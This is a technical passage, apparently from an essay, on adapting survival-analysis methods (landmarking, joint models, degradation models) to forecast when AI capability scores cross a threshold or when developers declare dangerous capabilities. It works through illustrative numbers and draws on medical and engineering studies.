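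In practice the gain can be small. *Dynamic Prediction of Survival in Cystic Fibrosis* (Keogh, Seaman and colleagues, 2018) predicted the survival of 6,181 British adults with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. The predictions improved only slightly when the researchers combined the last recorded values with levels and slopes from a mixed model for lung function and weight. Using the levels and slopes instead of the last values made the predictions worse. The researchers chose to use only the last values, partly because a doctor could then make a forecast from one visit.

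A patient's lung function usually changes slowly, so its current level provides much of the information about the next two years. AI scores may well behave differently. The series in the worked example gained more than two and a half doublings in one year, and when it reaches the threshold depends heavily on how fast it grows.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster has fitted a binary regression to many past series and obtained

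logit p = −0.5 − 1.0 × gap + 15 × slope

The coefficients are invented. p is the probability of crossing within 12 months, logit p is its log-odds, gap is the threshold minus the score at the landmark, and slope is in points a month. Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds of crossing by exp(−1), or about 0.37. Each extra 0.01 points a month of slope multiplies them by exp(0.15), or about 1.16.

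At month 12, the forecaster can summarise the worked series in at least two ways. A straight line fitted to all five scores has a slope of 0.21 and reaches 2.43 at month 12, which is 2.57 short of the threshold. The last two scores alone give a slope of 0.255 and a gap to the threshold of 2.48.

| Summary | Gap | Slope | logit p | Probability of crossing by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all five scores | 2.57 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 52% |
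| Last two scores | 2.48 | 0.255 | 0.845 | 70% |

Most of the difference comes from the slope. The series gained more in each quarter than in the one before, and the fitted line averages over that speed-up. Five scores are too few to tell whether the speed-up is real, in which case 52% is too low, or noise, in which case 70% is too high.

Stale data can change a forecast as much as the choice of summary does. If the developer had skipped the month-12 test and carried forward the month-9 score of 1.755, the gap would be 3.245. With the slope of 0.225 from months 6 to 9, the forecast would drop to 41%.

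Both rows of the table use the same coefficients to isolate the effect of the summary. A real analysis would fit the regression separately for each kind of summary. Slopes based on two scores are noisier, so the regression would probably give them a coefficient below 15, and the two forecasts would move closer together.

At month 15 the forecaster repeats the exercise. Suppose the same coefficients still apply and the window again runs for 12 months, now to month 27. If the new score is 3.2, the forecast is 75% using the last two scores and 71% using a line through all six. If the new score is 2.9, the forecasts are 33% and 63%. This 0.3-point difference moves the first forecast by 42 percentage points and the second by 8. METR's uncertainty is often a full point either way, though some of that error is common to all the scores.

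Forecasts in medicine can change just as sharply when they are updated, and sometimes the new forecasts are right. Ferrer and colleagues followed two prostate cancer patients whose blood readings were similar about a year and a half after radiotherapy. A year later, one man's readings had risen sharply and the other's had kept falling. Every model they tried now gave the first man a chance of recurrence above 70% and the second a chance below 11%. The first had a recurrence three years after treatment, and the second had none in 13 years of follow-up.

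### Several landmarks in one model

A separate regression at each landmark wastes data, because the effect of a given gap at month 12 is probably similar to its effect at month 15. The analyst can instead stack the landmark data sets and fit a single model, often called a supermodel. Developers A, B and C in the earlier table would supply five rows. B has no row at month 12, but its row at month 6 would still help to estimate the coefficients.

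Taylor, Suresh and Tsodikov (2017), in *Dynamic prediction of event times using longitudinal data*, set out the main choices. The simplest supermodel gives each landmark its own baseline hazard and uses the same coefficients throughout. Another lets the coefficients change smoothly with the landmark time, an idea that goes back to van Houwelingen. The most economical also shares one baseline hazard across landmarks and moves it up or down with a smooth function θ(s):

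hazard(t | s) = h0(t) × exp(θ(s) + β(s) Z(s))

Keogh and colleagues compared such models on their cystic fibrosis data, using a landmark at every age from 18 to 50. They measured how often a model assigned the higher risk to whichever of two patients died first. For two-year survival, separate models did so for 84.1% of pairs and the simplest supermodel for 87.3%. The improvement mattered most at older ages, where there were few patients. Letting the coefficients vary with age changed little, and a shared baseline hazard made the predictions considerably worse. The researchers chose the simplest supermodel.

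Stacking adds rows much faster than it adds evidence. The 33 cystic fibrosis data sets contained 43,592 rows but only 931 deaths, and the average patient appeared about seven times. Keogh and colleagues used robust standard errors, which allow for this repetition, because ordinary ones are calculated as if each row were a different person. Ten AI developers at six landmarks would give up to 60 rows but at most ten crossings.

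### Series that drop out during the window

Fitting a binary regression requires knowing whether each series crossed the threshold by s + w. At the month-12 landmark, we don't know this for developer C, which stopped publishing at month 21. Leaving C out would discard nine months of evidence, and recording "no crossing" would bias the forecast downwards.

Pseudo-observations fill the gap. The analyst estimates the overall probability of crossing in the window twice, once with all N series in the risk set and once without series i, using a survival method that allows for censoring. The pseudo-observation for series i is

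N × (estimate with everyone) − (N − 1) × (estimate without i)

Suppose one of four series crosses the threshold after 3 months, one drops out after 6, one crosses after 9, and one is still below the threshold after 12. After the first crossing, three quarters of the series remain below the threshold. After the second, half of the two still being observed remain below it, so the estimated probability of crossing within 12 months is 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Without the series that dropped out, it is 2/3. The pseudo-observation for that series is 4 × 0.625 − 3 × 2/3 = 0.5, between the values for a known crossing and a known non-crossing.

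The analyst computes such a value for every series and regresses the values on the summaries. Individual values can fall below 0 or above 1. In this example, the last two series get 1.5 and −0.5, although the average over all four is still 0.625. When no series drops out, every value is 0 or 1 and the method becomes an ordinary binary regression.

Ferrer and colleagues point out that this avoids the Cox model's assumption about hazards, because the regression describes the probability at the end of the window directly. Paukner, Ladner and Zhao (2024), in *Dynamic risk prediction of survival in liver cirrhosis*, applied it alongside the Cox version to patients' health records. It also suits AI scores, because tests often show only that a crossing fell between two releases, and a binary outcome needs an exact date only if s + w falls between those releases.

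### What the method assumes

Landmarking assumes that the past series are comparable with the new one. If most of the past rows come from a period of slower progress, when slopes tended to fade, the regression may give too low a probability of crossing to a series whose slope is growing. Keogh and colleagues included the calendar year as a variable because survival with cystic fibrosis had improved over the decades. That variable would help less with AI series, which all cover the same few years.

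The window must also contain enough crossings. Even with no predictors, ten crossings among 20 independent series give an estimate of 50% with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 72%. Also estimating the effects of gap and slope widens the interval for most new series. Ferrer and colleagues had this problem even with simulated samples that started with 1,000 patients, far more than the number of AI developers. At the year-five landmark, the landmark model failed to produce usable estimates in 14 of 500 samples.

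The Cox version also assumes proportional hazards, meaning that a given difference in the summaries multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout the window. This assumption is usually false because a score from month 12 becomes less informative over time.

An invented example shows how fast the effect can fade. Suppose developers that have adopted a new training technique cross at a rate of 5% a month and the others at 1%, and the others adopt the technique at a rate of 10% a month. At the landmark, adopters have five times the hazard of non-adopters. A year later, about 64% of the original non-adopters that have still not crossed have adopted the technique too. A formula from Putter and van Houwelingen (2016), in *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, gives the ratio at that point:

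5 / (1 + 4 × 0.64) = 1.4

A landmark Cox model estimates a single ratio, roughly an average over the window. In one simulation, the true coefficient was 1 and the landmark estimate was about 0.5. When the groups mixed four times more slowly, the estimate was about 0.83. Such an average can still give a reasonable probability for the whole window, which is one reason for ending follow-up at s + w. It is less reliable for dates inside the window, and longer windows give the effect more time to fade.

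Finally, the gaps in the data must be uninformative. According to Rizopoulos and colleagues, landmarking requires that the timing of measurements not depend on the marker or on when the event will happen, that missing measurements be missing purely by chance, and that units not drop out because of their earlier readings. Doctors break the first condition when they ask a worsening patient to return sooner, and an AI developer would break it by testing more often near a threshold. If developers stopped publishing as they approached a threshold, slower series would be overrepresented in the risk sets, and the forecasts would be too low.

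### Forecasts that contradict one another

The main theoretical objection to landmarking concerns whether its models are consistent with one another. *A Framework for Consistent Prediction Rules Based on Markers* (Nielsen and Jewell, 1991) sets out a condition that any rule for predicting events from changing measurements should satisfy. A forecast made today must equal the average of the forecasts the same rule would make later, taken over the measurements that might arrive in between.

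Suppose the month-12 model gives a 52% chance of crossing by month 24, including a 4% chance of crossing by month 15. In the 96% of cases with no crossing by month 15, the month-15 model's forecasts for month 24 should average 50%, because 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.52. If they would instead average 60% over the scores that might arrive, the overall chance of crossing by month 24 would be 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.60, or about 62%, which conflicts with the month-12 model's 52%.

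The landmark procedure does not prevent this. The regressions at months 12 and 15 use different risk sets and different summaries, and neither describes how a score changes from one month to the next. Taylor and colleagues argue that valid predictions need both a model of how the marker evolves and a rule linking the marker to the hazard at every moment. Landmarking omits the model of the marker by design, so a forecaster who uses it can't calculate the average forecast for month 15 without a growth curve from another source.

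The usual Cox model makes the conflict worse because it assumes a constant hazard ratio. In the example of the training technique, the ratio is 5 at any landmark and falls afterwards, so the model can't be right at both month 12 and month 15. Suresh and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of joint modeling and landmarking for dynamic prediction*, worked out the form the landmark hazard would have to take in a simple case where patients can fall ill before they die. They found that neither the baseline hazard nor the effects of the covariates had a simple form, and suggested more flexible Cox models that should approximate the hazard better.

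Defenders of landmarking accept the point but deny that it invalidates the method. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the risk of a clinical event using longitudinal data*, treat each landmark regression as a working model that is useful so long as its predicted probabilities match what happens to units with similar histories. *Dynamic Prediction of Competing Risk Events using Landmark Sub-distribution Hazard Model* (2019) concedes the same point and defends its own method in the same way. Taylor and colleagues also accept that landmark models can predict about as well as joint models despite breaking the rule.

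Proponents of landmarking and of joint models disagree partly over how to compare the two methods fairly. Researchers usually simulate patients from a joint model, which puts landmarking at a disadvantage. Taylor and colleagues thought it essentially impossible to generate data from a sensible landmark model. *A comparison of two approaches to dynamic prediction* presents an algorithm that generates data for which all the landmark models hold at once. Neither method always performed better on such data.

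The defence is convincing for a single forecast over one fixed window, since past outcomes can show whether such forecasts were accurate. It is weaker when a decision combines several forecasts. A developer deciding whether to wait three months before starting security work needs to know how its forecast is likely to change by then, and landmark models provide no coherent way to predict this. Separate binary regressions for six and twelve months can even give a series a higher chance of crossing within six months than within twelve. A single Cox model covering the full twelve months avoids this particular contradiction, because its estimated cumulative hazard never decreases over time.

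### When there is only one series

All of this requires other series to learn from, but there are none for a record series, which tracks the best AI system to date. Until that series crosses the threshold, there are no crossings to fit a regression to.

Yao and colleagues show that a landmark can be a stage of progression instead of a date. They studied patients with chronic kidney disease, for whom the time since joining a study has little medical meaning, and proposed comparing patients at similar stages of the disease. Their method gives the most weight to past visits at which other patients most resembled the new patient. The number of months since a developer's first published score is just as arbitrary, so someone forecasting AI capabilities could compare series at similar distances from a threshold.

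This could make the comparison more meaningful when there are several series, but a single rising series passes each distance from a given threshold only once. To get more cases from it, the forecaster has to set lower thresholds and count how often the series climbed 2.48 points within 12 months. The series in the worked example has one complete 12-month window, from month 0 to month 12, in which it climbed 2.52 points, so it provides one success in one attempt. Windows starting at months 3, 6 and 9 add no cases yet because they have not ended.

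A longer record would help slowly, because each extra year of scores adds only one separate 12-month window. Seven years would contain seven, and many more overlapping windows that mostly repeat the same information. The forecaster would also have to make an assumption about the growth curve, that a climb from one hour to 5.7 hours is as likely as a climb from 5.7 hours to 32.

With a single series, the forecaster can still fix the window in advance, use only the scores available at the landmark, and repeat the forecast on schedule so that others can check it. But the probability has to come from a model of how the score grows and how far it deviates from that growth curve.

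## How to forecast with a joint model

Unlike landmarking, a joint model includes a growth curve, and it makes the hazard of an event depend on that curve. In this example, the event is a developer declaring that one of its models has reached a dangerous capability. The declaration can come at any score, but a higher score makes it more likely.

### The two equations

For series i at month t,

y_i(t) = m_i(t) + error

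h_i(t) = h0(t) × exp(γ w_i + α m_i(t))

The first equation is the mixed model introduced earlier. In it, y is the published score and m is the underlying score, previously written X, whose level and slope vary by series. In the second equation, h is the hazard of a declaration and h0 is the baseline hazard. The term w is a fixed feature of the developer, such as whether it has a legal duty to report dangerous capabilities, and γ is the effect of that feature. The association parameter, α, measures how strongly the hazard depends on the underlying score.

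For the worked series, the straight line through all five scores is m(t) = −0.09 + 0.21t. Suppose other developers' records give a constant h0 of 0.001 a month and an α of 1.2, and leave out w. A developer whose system can handle one-hour tasks, a score of 0, declares at a rate of 0.1% a month. Each doubling of task length multiplies that rate by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. The hazard is therefore 0.018 a month at month 12 and 0.38 a month at month 24.

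The total hazard between those dates is

∫ from 12 to 24 of 0.001 × exp(1.2 × (−0.09 + 0.21t)) dt = 1.43

The probability of a declaration by month 24 is therefore 1 − exp(−1.43), or 76%. Only 0.26 of the 1.43 falls in the first six months, so the probability of a declaration by month 18 is 23%. The landmark forecasts of 52% and 70% for the same series were for a different event, the score reaching 32 hours.

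### Fitting both equations at once

The random effects, b_i, link the two equations. They are series i's deviations from the average level and slope, and they determine m_i(t), which appears in both. A developer's scores therefore help estimate its hazard, and the date of its declaration helps estimate its slope.

The model makes two independence assumptions. Once b_i is known, the errors in the scores carry no information about when the declaration will come, and the error in one score carries no information about the error in the next. The likelihood of everything observed for series i is then

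L_i = ∫ [product of p(y_ij | b_i) over its scores] × h_i(T_i)^δ_i × exp(−∫ from 0 to T_i of h_i(u) du) × p(b_i) db_i

T_i is the month of the declaration, or of the last observation if there was none, and δ_i is 1 if there was a declaration and 0 otherwise. For each possible line, the formula multiplies how well the line fits the scores, how well it fits the declaration record, and how common such a line is among developers. The outer integral averages over all possible lines because nobody observes the true one.

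Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FastJM*, a guide to software for these models, that a censored series contributes to the event part only through its survival probability. On the worked line, a developer has a 58% chance of reaching month 20 without a declaration, and its hazard at that point is 0.139 a month. A developer that declared at month 20 would contribute 0.139 × 0.58, or 0.08, while one that had not declared by then would contribute 0.58.

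The software multiplies these likelihoods across all series and looks for the parameter values that maximize the product. Bayesian software instead combines the product with prior distributions and draws thousands of plausible sets of parameter values.

Both independence assumptions are doubtful for AI. Developers see test results, not underlying ability, so a score that is too high by luck could prompt a declaration. Successive scores from the same set of tasks, such as METR's, also share errors.

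### From the fitted model to a probability

The calculation above used a single line as if it were certain. Rizopoulos and colleagues give a procedure that allows for uncertainty in both the parameters and the line:

1. Draw one set of parameters (α, h0, the average line and the rest) from their estimated distribution.
2. Using those parameters, draw a level and slope for the new series, given its scores and the fact that it has had no event by the landmark time s.
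3. Compute the ratio S(s + w) / S(s), the chance of no event in the window.
4. Repeat many times, average the ratios, and subtract the average from one.

Suppose that at month 12 the scores leave three possible lines for the worked series, each equally likely. All three pass through 2.43 at month 12, and α and h0 are as before.

| Slope (points a month) | Total hazard, months 12 to 24 | Chance of declaration by month 24 | Probability of this line after silence to month 24 |
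|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.79 | 54% | 60% |
| 0.21 | 1.43 | 76% | 31% |
| 0.27 | 2.73 | 93% | 9% |

The forecast is the average of the three chances, or 75%. The last column shows why step 2 takes account of the absence of an event. If the developer published no more scores and made no declaration by month 24, the probability of the slowest line would rise from one in three to 60%, because a fast-growing series would probably have led to a declaration by then. The developer may also be slower than others to declare at any given score, a possibility this version of the model ignores.

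Ferrer and colleagues calculate the margin of error much as they do for landmark forecasts, but they don't need to reweight the series, because a formula describes the baseline hazard. They also describe a faster but less accurate method that uses only the most likely random effects for the new series.

### What the hazard depends on

The hazard can depend on features of the score other than its current level. *Functional forms in joint models for longitudinal and time-to-event data* (Oppong, Rizopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares the main alternatives, and the choice between them can largely determine a forecast. The four models in the table below all give the worked series a hazard of 0.018 a month at month 12. All have a constant baseline hazard, and the first two have an α of 1.2.

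| Hazard depends on | Value at month 12 | Value at month 24 | Hazard at month 24 | Chance of declaration by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 2.43 | 4.95 | 0.380 | 76% |
| Average level since month 0 | 1.17 | 2.43 | 0.084 | 40% |
| Current slope | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.018 | 20% |
| Random effects | Fixed | Fixed | 0.018 | 20% |

In a real fit, the baseline hazard could rise over time and bring these forecasts closer together.

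The slope of a straight line is constant, so it can't make the hazard rise by itself. Analysts often include it alongside the level. Rizopoulos (2014), in *The R Package JMbayes for Fitting Joint Models*, did this with 312 patients with a chronic liver disease. In the model with the level alone, a doubling of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was associated with 2.7 times the hazard of death or transplant. In the model with both terms, a patient whose bilirubin had risen by 50% within a year had 2.9 times the hazard of a patient at the same level whose bilirubin was steady.

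The accumulated area under the curve suits harms that build up with exposure, such as those from smoking. The total area grows over time even if the score stays flat, so the software Oppong and colleagues use divides it by the elapsed time. This gives the average level in the table. This form is hard to justify for declarations, because the average depends on the arbitrary date of a developer's first published score.

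With random effects alone, the hazard depends only on how far a series' level and slope differ from those of comparable series, so any change in the hazard over time has to come from the baseline hazard. This form is easy to compute, and Li and colleagues use it for their main models, but Oppong and colleagues report growing criticism that its coefficients are hard to interpret. It can still predict well. When Rizopoulos and colleagues tried four forms on 285 patients with replacement heart valves, random effects gave the smallest error in two-year predictions (0.113, compared with 0.173 for the current level), but ranked patients by risk slightly less well than the current level did.

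The form can also change the conclusion from the same data. Oppong and colleagues related white blood cell counts to survival in 680 patients with brain tumours. The 95% interval for the effect of the current count included zero, but a higher average count since the start of follow-up was clearly associated with a higher risk of death. Comparing the sizes of the coefficients doesn't show which form is better, because each has its own units. Here α was 0.011 for the current level and 1,464 for the acceleration.

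An analyst with no strong reason to prefer one form can combine forecasts from models with different forms. *Combining Dynamic Predictions from Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* (Rizopoulos, 2013) averages the forecasts of several models, with weights that differ between subjects and change as new scores arrive.

For declarations, the most natural choice may be the level a few months earlier, since a developer needs time to test a model and decide what to announce. With a three-month lag, the hazard at month 15 depends on the level at month 12, so a forecast for the next three months would not need to extend the growth curve.

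### What the joint model gains

The model handles measurement error and the gaps between tests by estimating the underlying score at every moment. The heart-surgery tutorial *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Markers and Time-to-Event Outcomes* shows how much this can matter. It relates the width of the aortic root to later valve leakage in 345 patients, and compares the joint model with a Cox model that holds each measurement constant between visits. The Cox model estimated that an extra millimetre raised the hazard by 4% when it applied each measurement to the period before the visit, and by 36% when it applied the measurement to the period after. The joint model estimated 14%, or 15% once it allowed for the leak having begun at some point between visits. Nobody knows the true figure, but the joint estimate does not depend on an arbitrary choice between the two periods. AI systems are also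 tested months apart, and their scores change in between.

Like any mixed model, the joint model borrows information across series. Unlike two-stage landmarking, it carries the uncertainty about each slope into the forecast.

A joint model can also give unbiased forecasts under some patterns in the data that bias landmarking. According to Rizopoulos and colleagues, the timing of tests, missing scores and the end of observation may all depend on earlier recorded scores, provided the model is roughly correct. A developer could therefore test more often after a high score, or stop publishing after one, without biasing the forecast. This does not hold if a developer withholds a result because it is alarming, since the gap then depends on a score that nobody else has seen.

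A joint model uses the same fit at every landmark time, so its forecasts are consistent with one another, which separate landmark regressions don't guarantee. On the worked line, the chance of a declaration by month 18 is 23%. If there is none by then, the chance of one in the next six months is 69%. The chance by month 24 is therefore 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.69, or 76%, which matches the forecast made at month 12.

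The limited evidence on accuracy favours joint models. In the heart-valve data, the joint model using the current level had an average error of 0.173, against 0.189 for the matching landmark model. In simulations by the same researchers, joint models were more accurate in three of four scenarios and about equal in the fourth. However, the simulated data were generated from joint models, as they usually are, and the fitted models had the correct type of growth curve. According to the heart-surgery tutorial, a joint model may do worse than landmarking when its curve is badly wrong.

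### What it costs

A joint model needs a growth curve for the whole period, including the future. In the worked example, the hazard rises twentyfold between months 12 and 24 only because the line continues to rise. Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos (2026), in *Extended Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data*, suggest capping the curve at a chosen date if later values would be unreliable, so that the hazard after that date depends on the last value before it. Capping the worked line at month 18 lowers the forecast from 76% to 53%. This limits the error from extending a wrong curve too far, but it assumes that changes in the score after month 18 don't affect the hazard, which is unlikely if scores keep climbing.

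The baseline hazard also has to cover the forecast window. A clinic measures time from each patient's treatment, so it can use data from earlier patients to estimate the hazard in the years a new patient faces. If an AI forecaster uses calendar months, there are no data yet for months 12 to 24, so the constant h0 of 0.001 in the example is an assumption. Measuring time from each developer's first model would let the forecaster use data from older developers to forecast for newer ones, but only if the time since a first model matters more than the date.

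Computation used to be a serious obstacle. The likelihood has no simple formula, so software evaluates it at a grid of values of the random effects. With six grid points for each random effect, a level and a slope require 36 evaluations per series. Four benchmarks, each with its own level and slope, would require 6^8, or about 1.7 million. Li and colleagues avoid the large grid with a normal approximation. Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos fitted a basic joint model to 500 simulated patients with 5,833 measurements in four seconds, so a simple model of AI scores would take negligible time. The Bayesian algorithm is more likely to fail to reach stable estimates when the data set is small. If longer runs don't help, Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos advise using a simpler model.

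Events are the scarcest input. Rizopoulos cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events for each parameter in the hazard equation, so even the simplest version, with two parameters (α and a constant h0), would need 20 to 40 declarations. In the liver data, 169 events gave a 95% interval for α from 1.24 to 1.62. If precision scales with the square root of the number of events, ten events would have given an interval from about 0.6 to 2.2.

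An error in α can change the forecast substantially. With h0 still at 0.001, an α of 1.0 gives the worked series a 46% chance of a declaration by month 24, and an α of 1.4 gives 97%. A real fit would usually pair a lower α with a higher h0, which would narrow the gap.

A forecaster can get more events by counting each developer's declarations about different dangers. Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos describe joint models for recurring events, which add a random effect, called a frailty, to account for units that have events unusually often. Here the frailty would account for developers that are quick to declare. But pooling declarations about biology and cyberattacks would assume that both depend on the score in the same way. Dropping that assumption would add parameters, which would offset much of the benefit of the extra events.

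### One series and no declaration

An analyst can estimate a line and the noise around it from the five scores of the worked series alone, though not precisely. The analyst can't estimate how much lines vary between developers, because a single line can't be split into an average and a deviation from it. The analyst also can't estimate γ, because there is no second developer with a different value of w.

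The only evidence for fitting the hazard equation is that no declaration came in the first 12 months, which is compatible with very different baseline hazards. In the table, α stays at 1.2.

| Baseline hazard (per month) | Chance of no declaration by month 12 | Forecast for months 12 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 93% | 76% |
| 0.003 | 81% | 99% |

A year without a declaration is only about 1.2 times as likely under the lowest value as under the highest, yet the forecasts range from 13% to 99%. The best-fitting value of h0 is zero, which makes a declaration impossible and leaves α with no effect on the fit. Bayesian software would still produce a probability, but because the data contain so little information, it would depend mainly on the prior distributions for h0 and α.

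## When the event is the score crossing the threshold

If T is the first month in which the underlying score m(t) reaches a threshold c, then anyone who knows the path of m(t) also knows T. By contrast, the date on which a developer declares a danger depends on the developer's judgement, so it is uncertain even to someone who knows the underlying score exactly.

### The hazard equation drops out

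The hazard of this event is zero while m(t) is below c, and the event is certain as soon as m(t) reaches c. The joint model's hazard, h0 × exp(α m(t)), can't match this exactly because it is above zero at every score, but it comes close when α is very large. Suppose the hazard is 1 a month at the threshold. With α at 1.2, the worked line builds up a total hazard of nearly 4 before it reaches the threshold of 5, so the model gives a 98% chance that the event happens before the crossing. With α at 100, almost every event falls within a week of the true crossing. Raising α further always improves the fit, so there is no best value to estimate. In practice, noise and gaps between tests could produce a finite estimate, but it would mostly reflect how precise and frequent the tests are.

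The event part of the likelihood equals one for lines that cross the threshold on the recorded date and zero for all other lines. If the forecaster took that date from the scores, the event part adds no information, and the joint model reduces to the mixed model for the scores, extended until it reaches the threshold c.

A close medical counterpart is the abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the main artery from the heart. Surgeons usually consider operating once its diameter reaches 55 mm. Sweeting and Thompson (2012), in *Making predictions from complex longitudinal data, with application to planning monitoring intervals*, used 8,941 scans of 1,046 men to forecast when a man's aneurysm would reach that size. They called joint modelling "inappropriate" for this because the threshold is an aspect of the measured process itself. Sweeting (2017), in *Using predictions from a joint model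 for longitudinal and survival data*, used the same screening study to forecast rupture, which can happen at any diameter. The joint model could therefore estimate an association between diameter and rupture, and found that each extra millimetre went with a 9% higher hazard at a given rate of growth.

A forecaster who used the declaration model to predict when the score will cross the threshold could be badly wrong. For the worked series, that model gives a 23% chance of an event by month 18, when the fitted line is at 3.69, still 1.3 points below the threshold. That is a reasonable chance that a cautious developer will have declared a crossing by then, but it is much too high as the chance that the score will have reached the threshold.

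Without a hazard equation, the forecaster needs no past crossings and can work from a single series. But the forecast then depends entirely on the growth curve and on how far the score might stray from it.

### What landmarking can still learn

A landmark regression does not model the path after the landmark, so none of this affects it. Noisy scores up to month 12 leave the crossing date uncertain, and past series show how long similar gaps took to close. If 20 earlier series were about 2.5 points short of their thresholds and gaining about 0.2 points a month, and 11 of them crossed within a year, the estimate is 55%, whatever shape their growth took. Some of the 11 may have sped up after the landmark, which a straight line would have missed.

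The Cox version of landmarking suits this event poorly because it assumes a constant hazard ratio. If scores rise 0.21 points a month, a series half a point below the threshold should cross it in two or three months, and a series 2.5 points below in about twelve. The first series has a far higher hazard in month 2, but by month 12 it has usually crossed and left the risk set. No constant ratio describes that pattern. A binary regression that predicts whether a series will cross within a fixed window does not need one.

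### Underlying, observed and record crossings

The date of a crossing depends on whether the threshold applies to the underlying score, to a test result or to the best result so far. Engineers who study wear usually apply it to the underlying path. *Optimal Stress Levels in Accelerated Degradation Testing for Various Degradation Models* (2019), for example, defines failure by the mean path and leaves out measurement error. A developer's policy is more likely to refer to a test result, because nobody can observe the underlying score directly.

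A noisy test score can reach the threshold before the underlying score does, and each new test is another chance for this to happen. Lin and Wason (2020), in *Efficient analysis of time-to-event endpoints when the event involves a continuous variable*, write the probability of no event by a given date as the probability that every reading so far was below the threshold. If the errors are independent, this is the product of the probabilities for the individual readings.

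If the worked line is exactly right, the underlying score reaches 5 just after month 24. If there is also a test every three months, and each test has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point (which roughly matches METR's factor of two in either direction), the chances are as follows.

| Month | Underlying score | Chance this test shows 5 or more | Chance that some test so far has |
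|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.06 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 18 | 3.69 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 21 | 4.32 | 9% | 9% |
| 24 | 4.95 | 46% | 51% |

Testing every month raises the final figure to 73%, although the underlying score is still below the threshold. If the policy required two monthly results in a row at 5 or above, the figure would fall to 18%, but the alarm would come later when the crossing is real. But all tests share some errors, such as a mistake in the human completion times. If the whole error were shared, extra tests would add no false alarms, and requiring a second result would not prevent any.

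Sweeting and Thompson found the same effect. A man whose scan showed 50 mm had more than a 1% chance of a reading of 55 mm or more on an immediate repeat scan. They also note that when a series ends in surgery, its last reading tends to be too large, because an overestimate helps to trigger the operation. The score that first crosses an AI threshold will tend to be too high for the same reason.

The record of a single series, meaning its highest value so far, first reaches a level when the series itself does, so it adds no new crossing date. *On competing risk and degradation processes* uses this fact for a randomly moving process. The record of the measured scores therefore crosses the threshold at the first observed crossing, and later low results can't reverse it.

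The record score across several developers crosses the threshold when the first developer's score does. If five developers each had a 14% chance of crossing by month 22, the chance that at least one did would be 53% if their crossings were independent, and 14% if they always crossed together.

### The chance that a straight line has crossed

Suppose the forecaster believes that the underlying score of the worked series follows a straight line but is unsure of its level and slope. The level at month 12 has a mean of 2.43 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the slope has a mean of 0.21 points a month and a standard deviation of 0.04. Both are normally distributed, and they are independent.

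A rising line has crossed by a given month exactly when its score in that month is at or above the threshold. After w more months, the score is the level plus w times the slope, so it is normal with

mean = 2.43 + 0.21w

variance = 0.15² + 0.04² × w²

The chance of a crossing by then is the chance that this score is at least 5:

Pr(T ≤ 12 + w) = Φ((2.43 + 0.21w − 5) / √(0.15² + 0.04² × w²))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Strictly, calculating π also requires dividing by the probability that the series had not crossed the threshold by month 12, but here that probability is practically one.

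| Month | Mean score | Standard deviation | Chance of a crossing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3.69 | 0.28 | Under 0.001% |
| 20 | 4.11 | 0.35 | 0.6% |
| 22 | 4.53 | 0.43 | 14% |
| 24 | 4.95 | 0.50 | 46% |
| 26 | 5.37 | 0.58 | 74% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.74 | 95% |

The median crossing is at month 12 + 2.57/0.21, or about month 24.2. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side, because a low slope delays the crossing by more than an equally unusual high slope advances it. There is a 5% chance of a crossing by about month 21 and a 5% chance of none by month 30.

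Uncertainty in the slope accounts for 91% of the variance at month 24. Halving the slope's standard deviation would cut the chance of a crossing by month 22 from 14% to 3%, while halving the level's would cut it only to 12%.

The two standard deviations are assumptions. An ordinary regression on the five scores gives about 0.08 for the level and 0.01 for the slope, but these figures assume a straight line, and five points close to a line are weak evidence that it will continue. It is also doubtful that the level and slope are independent. In such a regression, the slope and the level at the last date have a correlation of about 0.8, since a high final score raises both. With that correlation and the original standard deviations, the chance by month 20 rises from 0.6% to 2.4%, while the chance by month 24 barely changes. Early probabilities are more sensitive to these assumptions, and the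 curve that generated the worked scores does reach 5 at month 20.

The formula applies to the underlying score. A single test at month 20, with the same half-point error as before, would give a score of 5 or more about 7% of the time. Forecasts of 0.6% and 7% could therefore both be correct, for different definitions of the event.

In the aneurysm study, the crossing date was too uncertain to be useful. For a man whose first scan showed 50 mm, a straight-line model gave a median of 2.0 years to reach 55 mm, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 39 years. The upper limit was so high because some of the possible slopes were close to zero. A curved model lowered it to 10.5 years. Both models still gave a 23% chance that a scan one year later would show 55 mm or more, and Sweeting and Thompson recommended planning scans around such probabilities. The treatment of the first reading affected this chance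 more than the shape of the curve did. When they used the reading as measured, without pulling it towards the average of the other men, the chance rose to 35%.

### How engineers forecast wear

Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, measuring how a tyre, laser or circuit deteriorates and estimating when the deterioration will reach an unacceptable level. According to *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025), Lu and Meeker in 1993 were among the first to use repeated measurements on the same units for this purpose. Engineers call π the distribution of remaining useful life.

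*Accelerated Degradation Tests* (Meeker, Escobar and Lu, 1999) separates "soft" failures from "hard" ones. A soft failure occurs when degradation reaches a level somebody chose, such as a fluorescent lamp dimming to 60% of its original output. A hard failure occurs when the product stops working, as when an incandescent bulb burns out, and the amount of wear at that point varies from bulb to bulb. A score crossing is a soft failure, and a developer's declaration is closer to a hard one.

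*The Use of Degradation Measures to Design Reliability Test Plans* (Crowder and Lane, 2014) describes Lu and Meeker's procedure, in which the analyst first fits a curve to each unit's measurements, then estimates how the curve's parameters vary between units. For simple curves, a formula converts that variation into a distribution of failure times. For others, the analyst simulates many paths and calculates the proportion that cross the threshold by each date.

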